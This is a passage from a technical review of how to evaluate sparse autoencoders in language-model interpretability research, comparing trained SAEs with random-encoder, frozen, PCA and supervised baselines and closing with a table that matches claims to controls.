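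The comparison also depends on steering strength. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared steering along SAE directions with steering along random directions of the same length. At the strength fixed in advance, the random directions recovered 13.4% of the intended effect. At higher strengths they recovered up to 48%, because large changes of any kind moved the measurement.

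### What to report

Korznikov and colleagues end their revised paper with a four-step checklist for anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a new SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the frozen-decoder, soft-frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder controls with the same data and hyperparameters as the new SAE, using the recommended sampling method for each.
2. Score the SAE and all three controls on the metrics that support the argument.
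3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

The first step is useful because it fixes the sampling methods before researchers see the scores. But the checklist leaves out the fully random encoder with matched L0, even though that control needs by far the least compute. Training three frozen controls with three seeds each would take about 108 GPU-hours.

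It also has no baseline without an SAE. In the astronomy study, all 15 SAEs beat random directions, but only one beat PCA at the same sparsity. That one result is unreliable, because changing only the SAE's training seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points.

The checklist doesn't specify a minimum gap or require researchers to set one in advance. Researchers can use a decision rule and still read each metric separately, as long as the rule sets a minimum gap for each metric and specifies what happens to the claim if only some gaps are large enough.

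A full report would cover the six items in the table. The right-hand column lists them for Yang and colleagues' random encoder.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the researchers randomized | The encoder; the method doesn't use a decoder |
| What they matched, and how closely | Width exactly and mean L0 to within about 4%, but not the spread of L0 across tokens |
| Seeds | One random encoder; the confidence intervals cover only variation between queries |
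| Floor | 0.146 on Lean to Metamath with weighting, where guessing would score about 0.01 |
| Other baselines | Ordinary activations with and without corrections, text-based methods, and two trained retrieval models |
| Decision rule | Keep the title with at least 12 wins out of 16; change the claim with at least eight ties |

The clearest omission is in the third row. Drawing several random encoders would show whether the smallest wins, such as 0.012 for JavaScript, depend on which encoder was drawn.

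## What a win or a tie against random shows

If a trained SAE clearly beats several matched random encoders on a benchmark, its score must depend on something it learned in training, because width and L0 are equal. It could have learned the language model's own features, but it could also have learned the directions in which activations vary most, groups of similar tokens, or mixtures of features that happen to reduce the reconstruction error.

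### How far a win shifts the odds

A likelihood ratio divides the probability of a result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Suppose an SAE whose latents match the model's true features would beat random 95% of the time. An SAE that fits the data but whose latents match no true feature might well beat random just as often. If so, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and a win favours neither hypothesis.

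The table shows the effect of a win on some invented starting probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a win | Probability before | Probability after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latents match the model's features | 95% | 30% | 37% |
| The latents fit the data but match no features | 95% | 50% | 62% |
| Training added nothing the benchmark can use | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The win nearly eliminates the third hypothesis, with a ratio of 19 to 1 against it. The first hypothesis becomes slightly more likely, but only because the third has become less likely. The first is still 0.6 times as likely as the second.

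Korznikov and colleagues suggest that if an SAE substantially outperformed their frozen controls, this would be stronger evidence that it had learned real features. That holds only if an SAE that fits the data without learning real features would win by a smaller margin. Nobody knows how large a margin real features would produce on an actual language model. On Chanin's synthetic data, good and mediocre SAEs scored nearly the same on 16-latent probing.

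### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data to see whether good reconstruction implies correct features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both width and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

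In the easier version, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the harder version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

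Counting every feature equally makes the second result look worse than it is. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. So an SAE that recovered 8% of the features could have learned the ones responsible for over half of the firings. Strikingly, though, explained variance was the same for both.

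The experiment has no random control, but the variance one would explain is easy to calculate. In 100 dimensions, the 20 best-aligned of 3,200 random directions have an average cosine of about 0.28 with any given vector. If we weight each of these 20 directions by its cosine, add them up, and rescale the sum by one fitted constant, the result explains about 63% of the variance. A BatchTopK SAE that explains 67% would therefore beat random even though it had found 0.1% of the features.

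The same calculation weakens the comparison with real SAEs. The floor is about 41% for the width and L0 that Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma, close to the 43% they measured for an isotropic frozen decoder. Their trained SAE reached 85%, which covers about three-quarters of the distance from the floor to perfect reconstruction. On the artificial data, the SAEs' 71% covers less than a quarter of the corresponding distance. The experiment shows that an SAE can beat random with the wrong features, but the SAEs that did so fit their data much less well than SAEs fit Gemma's activations.

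TopK's success is also hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They call its advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because on Gemma the frozen versions of TopK came as close to the trained version as they did for other designs. But that argument relies on the same benchmarks that they consider unable to detect correct features, so TopK might recover more of Gemma's features than BatchTopK without scoring higher.

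Their data also had no correlations between features. They argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, and they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, which includes such correlations. TopK with 20 active latents explained 89.7% of the variance, and its average best cosine with the true features was 0.64. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained almost as much (89.1%), but its average best cosine was only 0.49. TopK therefore kept its advantage on more realistic data, and high explained variance still did not guarantee good recovery of the features.

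### Different seeds find different latents

Even if an SAE's latents are meaningful, another SAE with different latents may score just as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

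SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents across seeds, and smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting when it fired. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found this latent, even though both SAEs would presumably have beaten a random encoder.

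These results show that one SAE's latents are not a complete list of a model's features. They also show that training finds something reproducible, because two random dictionaries would have practically no pairs with a cosine of 0.7. Agreement was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, rose with longer training, and fell as the number of latents grew.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that much of the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Its main experiment compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. A typical latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though this test was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Removing latents that almost always reappeared damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many latents that almost never reappeared.

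The unstable latents also tended to lie in a lower-dimensional space that SAEs trained with other seeds recovered too. Suppose two SAEs cover the same three-dimensional space but divide it differently. One has latents along three perpendicular directions, and the other has a latent pointing equally between them. That latent has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three, so it fails the 0.7 test even though it lies entirely within the space they span.

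Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that latents are correct, either. When L0 is too low, mixing features together lowers the training loss for every seed, so runs with different seeds could produce the same mixtures.

Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data, even when most benchmark scores barely change with it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with versions trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared latent.

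| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents with the same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK latents shared | ReLU latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Benchmark scores changed much less. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, training on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million lowered the single-latent probing score from 0.805 to 0.756 and autointerp from 0.712 to 0.703, but raised RAVEL from 0.641 to 0.657.

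The agreement in the table may be too high for independently trained SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of paired latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. One of those two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. Among thousands of latents, two matching indices would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed, so agreement between them is weak evidence that training converges.

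Training SAEs on more data will not necessarily make their latents agree fully. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if four conditions hold. The most demanding is identifiability, which requires every optimal solution to contain the same features, in any order. If two different dictionaries minimize the loss equally well, two SAEs can learn different features no matter how much data they are trained on.

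### Better than random but no better than simpler methods

Showing that an SAE is useful requires a harder comparison, because a researcher who doesn't use one will use some other method that works. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, improved results. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data.

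With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the toolkit's average test performance, although the SAE probe was the best choice on 14 datasets. Adding them produced no average gain when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

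These are the same datasets on which Chanin's trained SAE beat a random encoder by 0.136. The two studies used different sizes of Gemma, but their results are compatible because an SAE can learn a lot about a task and still discard some information that a probe on the raw activations would use.

Steering means changing a model's activations so that it brings a chosen concept into its answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

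Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than simply adding the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. The concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which one might expect to help the SAEs. But if a description was wrong, the test may have used a latent that had little to do with the concept.

Later work supports that explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) keeps only latents with a strong effect on the model's output. Steering with these latents beat every other method that edits activations at one layer, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents by comparing their activations on Stack Exchange posts with the posts' tags. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute, but did worse than prompting.

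Better selection clearly helps, but the second comparison favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags and tuned the steering strength for each one, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts without checking which an SAE could steer. Applying the same selection to a random encoder's latents would show how much of the improvement comes from selection alone.

Supervised methods also need someone to name the concept first. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern tasks with known concepts, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones, such as an unexpected predictor of a health outcome. This defence is reasonable but needs its own test. An SAE's candidate concepts are useful if more of them hold up on new data than candidates from a random encoder or a simpler search.

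In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compare SAEs with a supervised dictionary, which they build using labels for the concepts known to matter in a given task. This sets a high standard, and the comparison works even if the SAE has learned a different but equally useful set of features. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they found recent SAE designs, including TopK, competitive with the supervised dictionary. That is much better evidence of usefulness than a win against random, though only for one task on a small model.

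### How much a tie can rule out

How much a tie shows depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. If the test has 95% power and a 5% false positive rate, a tie is 19 times as likely when the SAE has learned nothing relevant as when it has (0.95 / 0.05).

Few SAE comparisons have that much power. Given the noise Chanin measured over five runs, scoring the trained SAE and the random encoder three times each would detect their difference on TPP only about 60% of the time. A tie would then be weak evidence that the SAE learned nothing TPP can measure, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4.

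A more powerful test would still cover only one benchmark and one way of using the latents. For example, Yang and colleagues' learned code beat the random code at matching Lean theorems to Metamath only with rarity weights. A benchmark may also be saturated, like RAVEL at the later layers, or the control may have learned a good deal itself, as the frozen controls did.

If a trained SAE ties with the random-encoder baseline, its score is not evidence that its latents are meaningful, even if they are.

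### The precedent of saliency maps

Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar debate about saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested methods for producing these maps by randomizing the classifier. Some methods failed because their maps barely changed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result partly depended on the task. If the object stands out from its background in every image, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to the object, so similar maps could be correct for both. Some of the original conclusions no longer held on simple tasks designed to avoid this problem.

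Binder and colleagues (2023) found that both passing and failing the test can be misleading. Maps of uninformative noise could score well because they changed completely when the network was randomized. When researchers randomized only the upper layers, strong activations from the intact lower layers still tended to influence the output, so a good map should have stayed partly the same. They warned against using randomization as the main criterion for choosing an explanation method.

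Both criticisms apply to SAEs. When sparse probing uses texts that differ in obvious vocabulary, a random encoder has many useful cues, so the gap between it and a trained SAE may reflect the labels more than the SAE. A frozen control that keeps a trained encoder resembles a classifier with intact lower layers, and there is no reason to expect its score to drop to the minimum.

### Testing against explicit alternatives

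*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more general approach, in which researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

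It distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples in the right-hand column are from SAE research.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the seed or sample | TPP scores over three runs |
| Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Features that are not straight directions in activation space |
| Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well | SAEs that score alike but share 30% of their latents |
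| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Treating a high probing score as proof that the model uses the concept |

Random controls mainly help with the last of these problems, and more runs help with the first. Neither can solve non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem.

The proposed test runs the same analysis on many randomized versions of the system and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

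p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random versions. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With a single random encoder, it is 1/2, however large the gap between the trained and random scores. Researchers can use fewer than 20 if they assume a distribution for the random scores, but they need more than one to estimate its spread.

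The paper applied the test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations at each layer. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the middle layers beat the random copies.

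In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. Probes on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through randomized layers, and probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the randomized layers. Much of the apparent world map was already present in the embeddings, and the rest of the model added a smaller but real improvement.

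Besides full randomization, the paper suggests randomizing a few layers, shuffling labels, using partly trained models, and rotating the activations. For an SAE, a researcher could apply one random rotation to all of the trained encoder directions, which preserves the angles between them but destroys their alignment with the model's activations. After recalibrating L0, the researcher could test whether the SAE's score depends on that alignment or only on how its latents are spread out relative to each other.

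To separate two explanations that both beat random, researchers need a test for which the explanations make different predictions. The paper gives a small example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers who only switch units off will find that either A or B alone can explain the output. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 distinguishes the explanations, because the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone cannot predict.

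The equivalent for SAEs would be to find interventions for which two dictionaries predict different changes in the model's behaviour, and then run them. This could show which dictionary describes the model better, although a third might describe it better than either.

### Matching the control to the claim

Each claim about learned latents needs a comparison that could come out differently if the claim were false.

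| Claim | Control or test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training the encoder improved the score | Several matched random encoders | The trained SAE scores higher by more than the noise and the spread between draws |
| The score depends on each latent having the right decoder direction | Permuted decoder | The score falls |
| The SAE learned more than which directions vary most | Covariance-sampled encoder and PCA, both at the same L0 | The trained SAE beats both |
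| The latents reflect what the language model learned | SAE trained on a random-weight copy of the model | The trained model's latents do better at equal token entropy |
| The latents are reproducible | SAEs with different seeds and training data | Most latents recur, well above the level for random dictionaries |
| The training method can find true features | Synthetic data with realistic correlations and density | High recovery, including of rare features |
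| The latents are the model's own features | Interventions on which rival dictionaries disagree | The SAE predicts the model's behaviour better than its rivals |
| The latents are useful for a task | The best method without an SAE, such as prompting or logistic regression | The SAE does better, or adds something to the other methods |
| The latents separate known concepts well | Supervised feature dictionary | The SAE comes close to it |
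| The latents reveal unknown concepts | The same search with a random encoder, checked on new data | More of the SAE's candidates hold up |
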